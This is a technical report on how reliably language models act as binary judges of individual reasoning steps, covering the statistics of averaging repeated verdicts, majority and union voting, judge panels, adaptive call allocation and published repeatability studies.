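# Frontier language models as binary judges of reasoning steps: how reliable one verdict is, and what averaging repeated verdicts corrects

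## What a step-level judge does and why it is asked more than once

A step-level judge is a language model that grades written reasoning one step at a time. It receives a problem and a *trace*, the reasoning that someone (usually another language model) wrote in answer to it. Whoever runs the judge first divides the trace into *steps*, typically paragraphs. The judge then returns a *verdict* on each step, which in this report is always 1 for "flawed" or 0 for "correct". To *flag* a step is to give it a 1. "Judge" means the model together with its prompt and settings, since changing any of them can change the verdicts.

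Bad reasoning can reach a correct answer, so checking only the final answer, though easier, can miss errors that are visible in the steps. Suppose the problem is to add up the squares of all real solutions of x³ = 9x. A solver who divides both sides by x loses the solution x = 0 but can still get the correct total, 18, because zero squared adds nothing.

Developers use step verdicts to keep flawed traces out of training data, and as a reward signal during training so that a model earns credit for sound steps as well as for a right answer. Evaluators use them to find where a solution went wrong or to pick the best of several candidate solutions. In oversight, a judge can read another model's reasoning and pass suspicious steps to a person. A false flag matters little in data filtering, where it discards one usable trace out of many, but a missed flaw in oversight may be exactly what the system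 was meant to catch.

The usual way to divide reasoning into steps is to split the text at blank lines. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), a study of language models as judges of mathematical solutions, notes that this can fail for code and for text without blank lines, and instead uses a second model to insert markers between the steps.

### Prompted judges and process reward models

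A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model with grading instructions in its prompt. A *process reward model* does a similar job, but developers train it on labelled steps to output a number for each one, normally without writing any reasoning first. A process reward model that writes no reasoning gives the same trace the same scores every time, so a second run adds nothing. A prompted judge usually writes a chain of thought before its verdict. The chain differs from call to call, and sometimes the verdict does too.

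An evaluator can have a prompted judge grade all the steps in one call or make a separate call for each step. In a single call, the judge writes one chain of thought and then gives every verdict, so one misreading can spoil several verdicts. In separate calls, the judge sees the problem and the trace up to the step in question. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* favours separate calls because a long trace graded all at once may exceed the amount of text a model can handle, and because separate calls make the judge examine each step more thoroughly. But they also require more calls. Solutions in ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error, average 7.56 steps, so judging every step eight times takes about 60 calls per solution, compared with eight if the judge grades all the steps at once.

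### How one call could give a graded score

A language model writes one *token* (a word or word-piece) at a time. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts these numbers into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. Suppose the judge must finish with either "1" or "0", and write ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ for the two logits. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of a flag is

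P(1) = exp(ℓ₁/T) / (exp(ℓ₀/T) + exp(ℓ₁/T)),

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If ℓ₁ exceeds ℓ₀ by 1, the model outputs "1" with probability 0.73 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the figure rises to 0.88, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.62. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "1" every time.

A verdict of 1 drawn with probability 0.51 looks the same as one drawn with probability 0.99. If the interface also reported this *token probability*, a single call would give a graded score instead of only a yes or no. Interfaces that report it give its logarithm, the *logprob*.

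When a judge reasons before answering, the logprob of its final token would be less informative than it sounds, because it depends on the chain of thought that came before it. Once the judge has written that a step divides by zero, it will probably put nearly all its probability on "flawed", however close the question was at the outset. An evaluator wants the *flagging probability*, p, which is the chance that a fresh call to the same judge flags the step. This equals the final token's probability of being "flawed", averaged over all the chains of thought the judge might have written and weighted by how likely each one was. Evaluators often use repeated calls as a workaround for missing logprobs, but with a reasoning judge, repeated calls would remain useful even if every interface returned logprobs, because one logprob covers only one chain.

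### What the interfaces expose

OpenAI's restriction goes back to its first reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, traces it to o1-preview, released in 2024. According to another thread there, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a request that breaks the rule can return an error stating that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

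OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p (which cuts off unlikely tokens) and all logprob requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot use any of these with them. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms this for Astra in its entry of September 3, 2026. The restriction very likely carries over to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, although the November 17 entry on their release does not address this.

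Anthropic restricted the sampling settings more recently. Since Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 16, 2026, a request returns an error if it changes temperature, top_p or top_k (another cut-off on unlikely tokens) from its default. Claude Opus 5 has the same rule. For Anthropic's newest public model, the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out all three settings and adds that they cannot turn off the model's thinking. The guide lists no logprob option either. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that, on Amazon's cloud service, developers using the preceding version must set temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. An evaluator therefore cannot lower the temperature to make Claude's verdicts more repeatable and has to expect them to vary.

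GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are exceptions, as they accept logprob requests with reasoning switched off. Users in the forum thread on GPT-5.2 also got logprobs from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the requests they posted had reasoning set to "none". Anthropic's Opus 5 lets users switch reasoning off at high effort or below, but this does not restore the temperature setting. Switching reasoning off also reduces the quality of the judging. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* found that a reasoning model located errors considerably better than a larger model without long reasoning. That comparison used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and an evaluator who runs one on their own hardware can read every token probability directly.

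OpenAI also sells a service designed to return probabilities, the Decisions API, which was in beta from October 6, 2026 and generally available from October 22. It answers questions whose possible answers the developer fixes in advance, and one of its answer types estimates the probability that a condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). When Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, the service returned a probability of 0.0. A developer could also ask it "is this step flawed?" But the service runs on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest and fastest GPT-6 model, so its probability does not show how Astra would have answered.

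### Asking k times instead

For the strongest models, then, the evaluator estimates p by counting.

1. Fix the judge: the model, the prompt, the reasoning effort and the division into steps. Defaults are a trap here. Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high effort unless told otherwise and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a request that omits the setting changes more than the model when someone swaps one for the other. OpenAI's "chat-latest" label points to a model that the company regularly updates, and calls made on either side of an update come from two different judges.
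2. Put the same question to the judge k times, in k separate conversations. No call may contain an earlier verdict, or the calls are no longer independent.
3. Code each verdict 1 for "flawed" or 0 for "correct". Some calls may return nothing usable. Anthropic warns that thinking counts towards the output limit, so a low limit can end a call before the model has written any answer. Such failures probably fall mostly on hard steps, where the model thinks longest, and an evaluator who silently drops them will distort the average.
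4. Add up the verdicts and divide by k. The result estimates p, and for independent calls its variance is p(1 − p)/k.
5. If the application needs a decision, apply a threshold. A *majority vote* flags the step when more than half of the verdicts flag it. The *union rule* flags it when at least one does. An application that only ranks steps or traces can use the average as it stands.

The trace below is an invented example based on the equation from earlier. It contains two errors, the lost solution in step 1 and an addition error in step 4. A step counts as correct if it follows from the steps before it. The *gold label* is the reference label, which human experts normally set.

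| Step | Gold label | Five verdicts | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dividing x³ = 9x by x gives x² = 9. | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2. So x = 3 or x = −3. | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3. The squares of 3 and −3 are both 9. | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4. Their sum is 9 + 9 = 19. | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Individually, the five calls match the gold labels on 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the four steps. The majority vote matches on three. It corrects the two calls that wrongly flagged step 3, possibly because of the solution lost earlier, and the one call that missed the bad addition. But it also discards the only flag on step 1, the division by x. The union rule, which flags a step if any call does, would catch both errors but wrongly flag step 3. No threshold on the average gets all four steps right, because more calls flagged the sound step 3 than the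 flawed step 1. With five verdicts, though, the average can take only six values, and another five calls might well reverse the order of those two steps.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000, including thinking, costs 5.6 cents. Grading each step of an eight-step trace five times, with a separate call for each verdict, costs $2.24, or $2,240 for a thousand traces, before any discount for reusing the same input.

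Averaging repeated judgments is nearly as old as using language models as judges. G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, had GPT-4 grade generated text on numerical scales. They wanted to weight each possible score by its token probability, but GPT-4's interface did not supply these probabilities. According to *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), they instead set the temperature to 1, sampled twenty times and combined the scores according to their probabilities. If each score's share of the samples is used as its probability, the weighted score is the mean of the twenty ratings. When the only ratings are 0 and 1, with 1 flagging the step, that mean is the share of calls that flag it.

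The value of such an average depends on whether the judge agrees with itself when asked again, whether it agrees with experts, and whether averaging brings its verdicts closer to the experts' labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier call the first of these self-reliability and note that studies of language-model judges often leave it out. An evaluator can measure it without human labels, but by itself it is little evidence of accuracy, because a judge that answered "correct" to everything would agree with itself perfectly and miss every flaw. Measuring agreement with experts requires gold labels, however many calls the evaluator makes. Averaging should bring the verdicts closer to the experts' labels where the errors come from *sampling variance*, the variation between verdicts when the same judge gets the same question again, as with the stray flags on step 3. It does not remove *systematic error*,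 which remains however often the evaluator repeats the call. If the judge's true rate of passing step 1 is four in five, a majority vote over more calls will be more likely to miss the lost solution.

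## The statistics of averaging binary verdicts

### The error of a k-call average

Take one step with flagging probability p and gold label y (1 or 0, like the verdicts), and let p̂ be the average of k independent verdicts on it. The error, p̂ − y, has two parts: p̂ − p, which is the luck of these particular calls, and p − y, which is the gap between the judge's long-run answer and the truth. Squaring the sum and taking its expected value gives three terms. The cross term, 2(p − y) times the expected value of p̂ − p, is zero because p̂ equals p on average. That leaves

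mean squared error = (p − y)² + p(1 − p)/k.

The first term is the squared systematic error and the second is the sampling variance. Only the second depends on k. At k = 1 the sum simplifies to 1 − p for a flawed step and p for a correct one, which is the chance that a single verdict is wrong.

The table gives the values for p = 0.7. The standard error, the square root of the sampling variance, is roughly how far p̂ typically falls from p.

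| Calls | Standard error | Mean squared error if the step is flawed | Mean squared error if the step is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.132 | 0.532 |
| 20 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.492 |

On the flawed step, averaging five calls removes more than half of the error of one call, and going from 20 to 100 calls removes very little. On the correct step, averaging 100 calls still leaves 70% of the error, because the judge usually gets that step wrong.

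An evaluator can estimate the sampling variance from the verdicts alone, as p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1). This estimate is misleading when the verdicts are unanimous, because it is zero whatever the value of p. After five verdicts of "correct" and none of "flawed", the 95% upper confidence limit on p is 0.45, and after twenty such verdicts it is 0.14.

### What a vote converges on

If each of three calls independently flags a step with probability p, all three flag it with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). A majority therefore flags it with probability 3p² − 2p³. For a flawed step, majority voting raises the chance of a flag from 70% to 78% when p = 0.7, but lowers it from 30% to 22% when p = 0.3.

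Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact effect of adding two votes to any odd number of them. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the chance of a flag by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) · [p(1 − p)]ⁿ⁺¹ · (2p − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two extra votes can change the outcome only when the earlier ones split as evenly as an odd number allows, which is why the formula counts those splits. For p strictly between 0 and 1, every factor is positive except possibly 2p − 1. So each added pair pushes the result in the same direction, by less each time, and the direction depends only on whether p is above or below one half. With enough votes the majority flags every step with p above one half and no step with p below it. The gold label does not enter into it.

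| Step | One call | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Union of 3 | Union of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, p = 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 92% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Flawed, p = 0.3 | 30% | 22% | 8% | 66% | 98% |
| Correct, p = 0.05 | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 14% | 43% |

The union rule flags a step with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With three calls, it catches the second flawed step 66% of the time, three times as often as the majority rule, but it flags correct steps nearly three times as often as a single call.

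An even number of votes has a drawback, because a tie is not a majority. With four votes, three must be flags, so the step with p = 0.7 gets flagged only 65% of the time, compared with 70% for one call.

The majority and union rules both flag a step when the share of verdicts flagging it reaches a threshold. With a fixed threshold t, the result converges on whether p exceeds t as the number of calls k grows. The union rule's threshold is 1/k, which falls with more calls, so the rule eventually flags every step with p above zero. A fixed threshold below one half can do better than either rule. Suppose all flawed steps had p = 0.3 and all correct ones had p = 0.05. Flagging a step when at least four of twenty verdicts flag it would catch 89% of the flawed steps and wrongly flag 1.6% of the correct ones. Real steps are not so neatly separated, and the evaluator needs gold labels to choose t.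 If a flawed step has a lower p than a correct one, no threshold gets both right, however many verdicts are averaged.

### Condorcet's theorem and repeated calls

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* (2021), it applies when a group chooses between two possible answers by majority vote. The theorem assumes competence, meaning that each voter has the same probability above one half of being right, and independence between the voters. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter's probability is instead below one half, the majority's chance approaches 0.

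For human voters, the assumption most likely to fail is independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". They prove an alternative theorem in which large groups remain fallible but still do better than small ones. Separate calls to a judge are closer to independent than jurors' votes are, but the competence assumption fails on some steps, where the judge's chance of being right, q, is below one half. This chance equals p on a flawed step and 1 − p on a correct one.

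Viewed across many steps, the same problem looks like a failure of independence. If the judge gets a step wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, because the step is likely to be one that it finds hard. This is why single-call accuracy does not show what voting will do. Consider three imaginary judges, each right in 75% of single calls:

- The first has q = 0.75 on every step. Three votes raise its accuracy to 84%, and more votes take it towards 100%.
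- The second is always right on three quarters of the steps and always wrong on the rest. Voting leaves it at 75%.
- The third is always right on 60% of the steps and has q = 0.375 on the other 40%. Three votes lower its accuracy to 73%, and more votes take it towards 60%.

If the evaluator has gold labels for a sample of steps, two calls per step are enough to set tight limits on the accuracy of a majority vote over any number of calls. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how to calculate these limits from the share of right answers and the share of pairs with two right answers. For a judge that is right more often than wrong, three votes are certain to be more accurate than one if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Using three votes instead of one changes accuracy by at most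 half the rate at which the two calls disagree.

Liu tested voting with small open-weight models on two yes-or-no language tasks, one of which was deciding whether two questions are duplicates. On one task, Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2 gave inconsistent answers on only about 0.6% of examples, so voting could change very few results. For Llama 3.1-8B, the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 percentage points at temperature 0.2 to 2.57 at temperature 2.0, but single calls became less accurate, so a larger gain from voting can simply mean that the single calls were noisier.

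In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) forecast the result of a vote from the single-call accuracy and ρ, the correlation between the correctness of two calls on the same item. They assume that q varies across items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that ρ sets its spread. Under that assumption, a judge with 85% accuracy and ρ = 0.7 gains about half a percentage point from three votes, compared with 8.9 points if the calls were independent.

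When they sampled one judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses, the independence formula's predictions of the jury's accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points, while the corrected formula's were off by 0.8. Correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and from 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. These values may differ for step verdicts, but they show that the independence formula can be badly wrong even when every call is a fresh one.

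### Averages over many steps

Often the evaluator wants one figure for a whole collection, such as the share of steps that the judge flags. The steps are then a sample too, and a different set would have given a different figure. Let v be the total variance of a single verdict on a randomly chosen step. It splits into the variance of p between steps and the average of p(1 − p) within them. If r is the share that lies between steps, averaging k calls on each of n independent steps gives a variance of

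v(r + (1 − r)/k)/n.

Extra calls shrink only the second term in the bracket. Extra steps shrink everything.

Suppose a judge flags 42% of 1,860 steps and r = 0.8. Then v = 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244, and the options compare as follows.

| Design | Calls | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,860 steps, one call each | 1,860 | 1.14 |
| 1,860 steps, five calls each | 9,300 | 1.05 |
| 1,860 steps, unlimited calls | unlimited | 1.02 |
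| 9,300 steps, one call each | 9,300 | 0.51 |

Judging 2,325 steps once each would be as precise as judging the original 1,860 an unlimited number of times. Treating the 9,300 verdicts in the second design as independent would give a standard error of 0.51 instead of 1.05. Miller (2024) warns against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, and recommends averaging the repeats for each question before computing a standard error.

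Repeated calls reduce the variance more when r is small. In Miller's worked example, the probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so r is one third. Compared with one call per question, two calls cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of calls can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature cannot replace averaging repeated verdicts. In the same example, a temperature of zero turns every probability above one half into 1 and every one below it into 0. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single verdict is unchanged, and averaging can no longer reduce it.

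Evaluators who use human ratings can face the same choice between more items and more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that rated each document once with studies that rated half as many documents twice. Rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings. But the best split depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to compare two models against human judgments. Adding responses per item helped more when the metric was mean absolute error, while adding items helped more when the metric counted wins. Measuring how consistent a model is with itself requires repeats. For that purpose, *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) finds that the number of prompts and the number of calls per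 prompt should both grow roughly with the square root of the budget.

#### Steps from the same trace

The formula above treats the steps as independent, but steps in one trace share a problem, an author and often an early mistake. Let each trace have m steps, and let c be the correlation between verdicts on different steps of the same trace. If every verdict comes from its own call, the variance becomes

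v(r + (1 − r)/k + (m − 1)c)/n.

If the 1,860 steps come from 186 traces of ten steps and c is 0.3, the standard error of the single-call design nearly doubles, from 1.14 to 2.20 points. Making five calls per step lowers it only to 2.15, while using five times as many traces with one call per step lowers it to 0.98. When the judge grades a whole trace in one call, part of c comes from misreadings that affect several verdicts at once, and repeating the call averages out that part.

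The value of 0.3 is an illustration, but corrections of this size do occur. On three question sets with related items, Miller found that the corrected standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the uncorrected ones.

#### Comparing two judges on the same steps

Repeated calls help much more when an evaluator compares two judges, or two prompts for one judge, on the same steps. A step that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between steps cancels in the difference, but the call noise does not. Suppose both judges have v = 0.244 and r = 0.8, as above, and their flagging probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across steps. Ignoring clustering, the standard error of the difference between their flag rates is 0.86 points with one call per step and 0.56 with five, a reduction of about a third, compared with 8% for a single judge's rate.

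Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on standard tests and found that the noise from sampling answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 percentage points if one ignores that both models answered the same questions. Either pairing the answers by question or averaging repeated answers reduces it to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

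### False flags over a whole trace

If one flagged step is enough to reject a trace, even a low rate of false flags per step can lead to many correct traces being rejected. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, a correct ten-step trace is rejected with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and a correct thirty-step trace with probability 79%. To wrongly reject only 5% of correct ten-step traces, the judge would need a false-flag rate of about 0.5% per step.

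If each call has a 5% chance of flagging any given correct step, a majority vote over three calls lowers the false-flag rate per step from 5% to 0.7%, and the share of ten-step traces with at least one false flag from 40% to 7%. The union rule, which flags a step if any of the three calls does, raises that share to 79%. But an average of 5% could also mean that the judge always flags one correct step in twenty and never flags the others. If those steps are scattered at random, 40% of ten-step traces contain at least one, and a majority vote doesn't change that. If they cluster in the same traces, fewer traces are affected, but some of those will have several false flags.

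A graded trace score can have a related problem if it is taken from the worst step, the one with the highest average. The highest of several noisy averages tends to be one that came out too high by chance. For ten correct steps that all have p = 0.05, the correct score is 0.05, but the expected score is 0.40 with one call per step, 0.23 with five, 0.13 with twenty and 0.09 with a hundred. The bias grows with trace length. With five calls per step, a trace of thirty such steps has an expected score of 0.31. A ranking by worst step will therefore tend to put long traces below short ones of the same quality.

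One way to avoid this is to pick the worst step with one set of calls and score it with a fresh set. The second average is an unbiased estimate of that step's p, but it may underestimate the trace's highest p because the first set may have picked the wrong step.

### Panels of different judges

Repeated calls can bring an average only as far as one judge's p. A panel of different judges can get closer to the truth, because their systematic errors may partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how much of their error the judges have in common. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, include the standard result. If each of m judges makes errors with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

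σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

As m grows, the variance of the average falls towards σ²ρ but not below it. The formula is the same as for averages over steps, with ρ in place of r.

JudgeMoE is a method for weighting several judges' scores differently on each example. Liu and colleagues tested it with six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which graded summaries, dialogue, translations and other text. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.78 for all six and 0.71 for a selected group of three. If the judges were equally accurate, a plain average would have 81% of one judge's error variance with all six and 80% with the selected three, so doubling the panel would not have reduced the error variance.

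Adding reworded prompts for the same models did not help. When Liu and colleagues expanded a pool of two models to six judges by adding two reworded prompts for each model, the mean correlation between judges rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.405 to 0.388.

The floor can also be expressed as an effective number of independent judges, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The six judges above are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that this number has a ceiling when errors are positively correlated. In the formula the ceiling is 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, no panel is equivalent to more than two independent judges. The result in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. In that study, the best single judge did better than the majority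 of the panel.

The formula underestimates the error when the judges' errors don't average zero. If all the judges are too lenient, for example, the square of their shared leniency is added to the floor.

By the same reasoning, when the total number of calls is fixed, adding judges is better than repeating calls to the same ones. With m judges and k calls to each, the call noise in the average depends only on the total, mk, while the systematic error shrinks only as m grows. Six judges called once each therefore give a more accurate average than two judges called three times each, as long as all six are about equally good and their errors are no more strongly correlated than those of the two. In practice, the extra judges may well be weaker.

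### Spending calls where the verdicts vary

So far every step has received the same number of calls. This wastes calls on steps where the judge nearly always gives the same verdict, because the sampling variance p(1 − p)/k is almost zero for those steps and largest for steps with p = 0.5.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) treats the division of judge calls among items as a bandit problem, in which a gambler decides which of several slot machines to play next. Each item is a machine, and each call returns a noisy score. The aim is to spend a budget of B calls on n items so that the largest error in any item's average score is as small as possible, where error is the distance from the judge's own long-run average. The paper assumes that the noise averages zero around the true score, so this long-run average equals the true score and the judge has no systematic error.

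If the evaluator knew each item's variance σᵢ², it could use the paper's first algorithm, ROBIN, which always sends the next call to the item with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of calls that item has had. Each item's share of the calls ends up proportional to its variance. Consider 1,000 steps and 10,000 calls, with p = 0.5 on 100 of the steps and p = 0.02 on the other 900. Equal allocation gives each step ten calls, which leaves a standard error of 0.16 on the steps with p = 0.5. ROBIN would give those steps about 59 calls each and the others about five, for a standard error of about 0.065 on every step.

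In reality the variances are unknown. The second algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, works in two stages:

1. Call the judge the same number of times on every item, and estimate each item's variance from the scores.
2. Continue as in ROBIN, but use an upper confidence bound in place of the true variance, and update it after each call. The bound is the estimated variance multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards 1 as calls accumulate, which guards against neglecting an item too early.

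Saha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is at most a constant times √((Σσᵢ²/B) · log(4nB/δ)). ROBIN achieves the same bound with known variances, apart from the constant and the logarithm. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and a long first stage of 16 log(4nB/δ) calls per item.

They tested the method on 1,000 prompt-response pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano rated every pair 30 times on each of four qualities, and the simulated calls drew from those ratings. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 with equal allocation and 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD. With equal allocation, the largest error was still 0.291 after 100,000 calls.

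The authors conclude that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many calls as equal allocation, but their results only partly support this. ROBIN-HOOD beat equal allocation at the same budget in all eight combinations of model and quality, but with half the budget it matched or beat equal allocation in only four. The first stage alone took about 20,000 calls, or 20 per pair, and its length depended on a setting the authors tuned on these experiments. With a poorly chosen value, the advantage had vanished by 50,000 calls. The method's guarantee does not cover the experiments, because with the chosen setting it would require a first stage of about 385 calls per pair, several times the whole budget.

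With binary verdicts, a step's first few can all agree, which makes its estimated variance zero. The upper bound is a multiple of that estimate, so it is also zero, and ROBIN-HOOD would not sample the step again while any other step had a positive estimate. With a first stage of five calls, a flawed step with p = 0.2 has about a one-in-three chance of getting five identical verdicts. Adding one imaginary verdict of each kind to every step before estimating the variance would avoid this problem.

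An evaluator who needs only a majority decision can save calls more simply by stopping once the remaining votes cannot change the outcome. With five votes, that happens as soon as three verdicts agree. For a step with p = 0.05, this takes 3.2 calls on average, and the decision is always the same as it would be after all five calls.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that the variance of repeated scores only weakly predicted a judge's errors on RewardBench 2, where the judge scores four responses and should give the best one the highest score. The AUC was about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also used a smaller model's variance to decide how many calls to make to a larger one. This reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight plain calls to the smaller model reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. The 74.9%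 figure comes from only about 340 test examples, but a weak result is consistent with the error formula. If the judge passes a flawed step nineteen times in twenty, its verdicts have low variance and a large systematic error, so a rule based on variance will usually miss the error.

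## Studies that repeat the same judgement

In a repeat-run study, researchers run the same judge model many times on the same input, with the same prompt and settings, and record how often the verdict changes. In most published studies, the judge compares two answers or grades a whole text, so the figures are only a rough guide to verdicts on single steps.

### Measures of repeatability

| Measure | Definition | Example |
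|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of runs that differ from the item's most common verdict | Seven of ten runs flag a step, so its flip rate is 30% |
| Unanimous share | Share of items with the same verdict in every run | 180 of 200 steps never change, so the share is 90% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) | Two runs disagree on 4% of steps where chance would give 9.5%, so alpha is 0.58 |
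| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Share of the variance in scores that lies between items, not between repeats | The variance is 3 between answers and 1 between repeats, so the ICC is 0.75 |

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers conventionally treat 0.8 as good. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer alpha to raw agreement, which misleads when one label dominates, as "correct" usually does among steps. If a judge flags 5% of steps and picks them at random each time, two runs will still agree on 90.5% of steps (0.95² + 0.05²), but alpha will be zero. The alpha example in the table assumes the same 5% flag rate and 96% agreement between runs. If the judge flagged half the steps, the same 96% would give an alpha of 0.92.

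For binary verdicts on many items, alpha equals r from the previous section, the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between steps. A published alpha therefore indicates how much repeated calls would improve an estimated average.

The unanimous share and the flip rate both depend on the number of runs. A step with p = 0.05 gets a unanimous result 66% of the time over eight runs, but 8% of the time over fifty. If both verdicts are equally likely for a step, its average flip rate is 38% over ten runs and 44% over fifty. Both are below 50% because whichever verdict happens to lead counts as the majority.

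### Fifty verdicts on close comparisons

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 tasks from ten categories, including coding, mathematics, writing and roleplay. Each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers fifty times at temperature 1, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall.

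The per-task figures imply that two calls on the same evaluation disagree at least 18% of the time. Yagubyan's estimate that about one evaluation in seven would change on a re-run is therefore slightly too low. It relies on the flip rate, which is the chance that one call differs from the majority, whereas a re-run compares two calls, either of which can differ from the majority.

Each judge had eight tasks with a flip rate above 20%, and these produced about 77% of all flips. In the per-task lists, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14, though the paper's summary table gives 8 and 10. Only two tasks were above 20% for both judges, about as many as chance would produce. The instability therefore seems to depend on the combination of judge and task, so an evaluator can't assume that if one judge's verdicts on a step change between runs, another's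 will too.

On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate, the share of trials that differed from its most common verdict, reached 56%. The flip rate cannot exceed 50% with a binary verdict, but this judge had three options, and its most common verdict, a tie, made up only 44% of the trials.

Yagubyan tested how many trials are enough by drawing random subsets of the fifty and checking how often a subset's majority verdict matched the majority of all fifty. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90% and eleven trials 95%. These figures are averages over very different tasks. On the 14 tasks with a mean flip rate below 10%, three trials were enough to reach 95%. On the other 15, it took fifteen trials to reach 90%, and fifty did not reach 95%.

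This analysis uses the judge's own majority verdict as its reference. Yagubyan calls outcomes that differ from it "incorrect", but a judge that preferred the worse answer in all fifty trials would be rated perfectly reliable. The majority is also uncertain when the verdicts are split almost evenly. If a judge chooses one answer 54% of the time, another fifty calls will give the opposite majority in about a quarter of cases.

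The judges also scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10, again fifty times. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and variation between repeats of the same question accounted for 45% of the variance in scores. The ICCs are low partly because Yagubyan deliberately paired good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little variation between items. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the quality of the answers had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of 0.92.

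### Order and wording

Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers in each trial, so the fifty inputs were not quite identical. A judge with no sampling noise that always picked the first answer would choose each answer about half the time, and its flip rate would be close to 50%.

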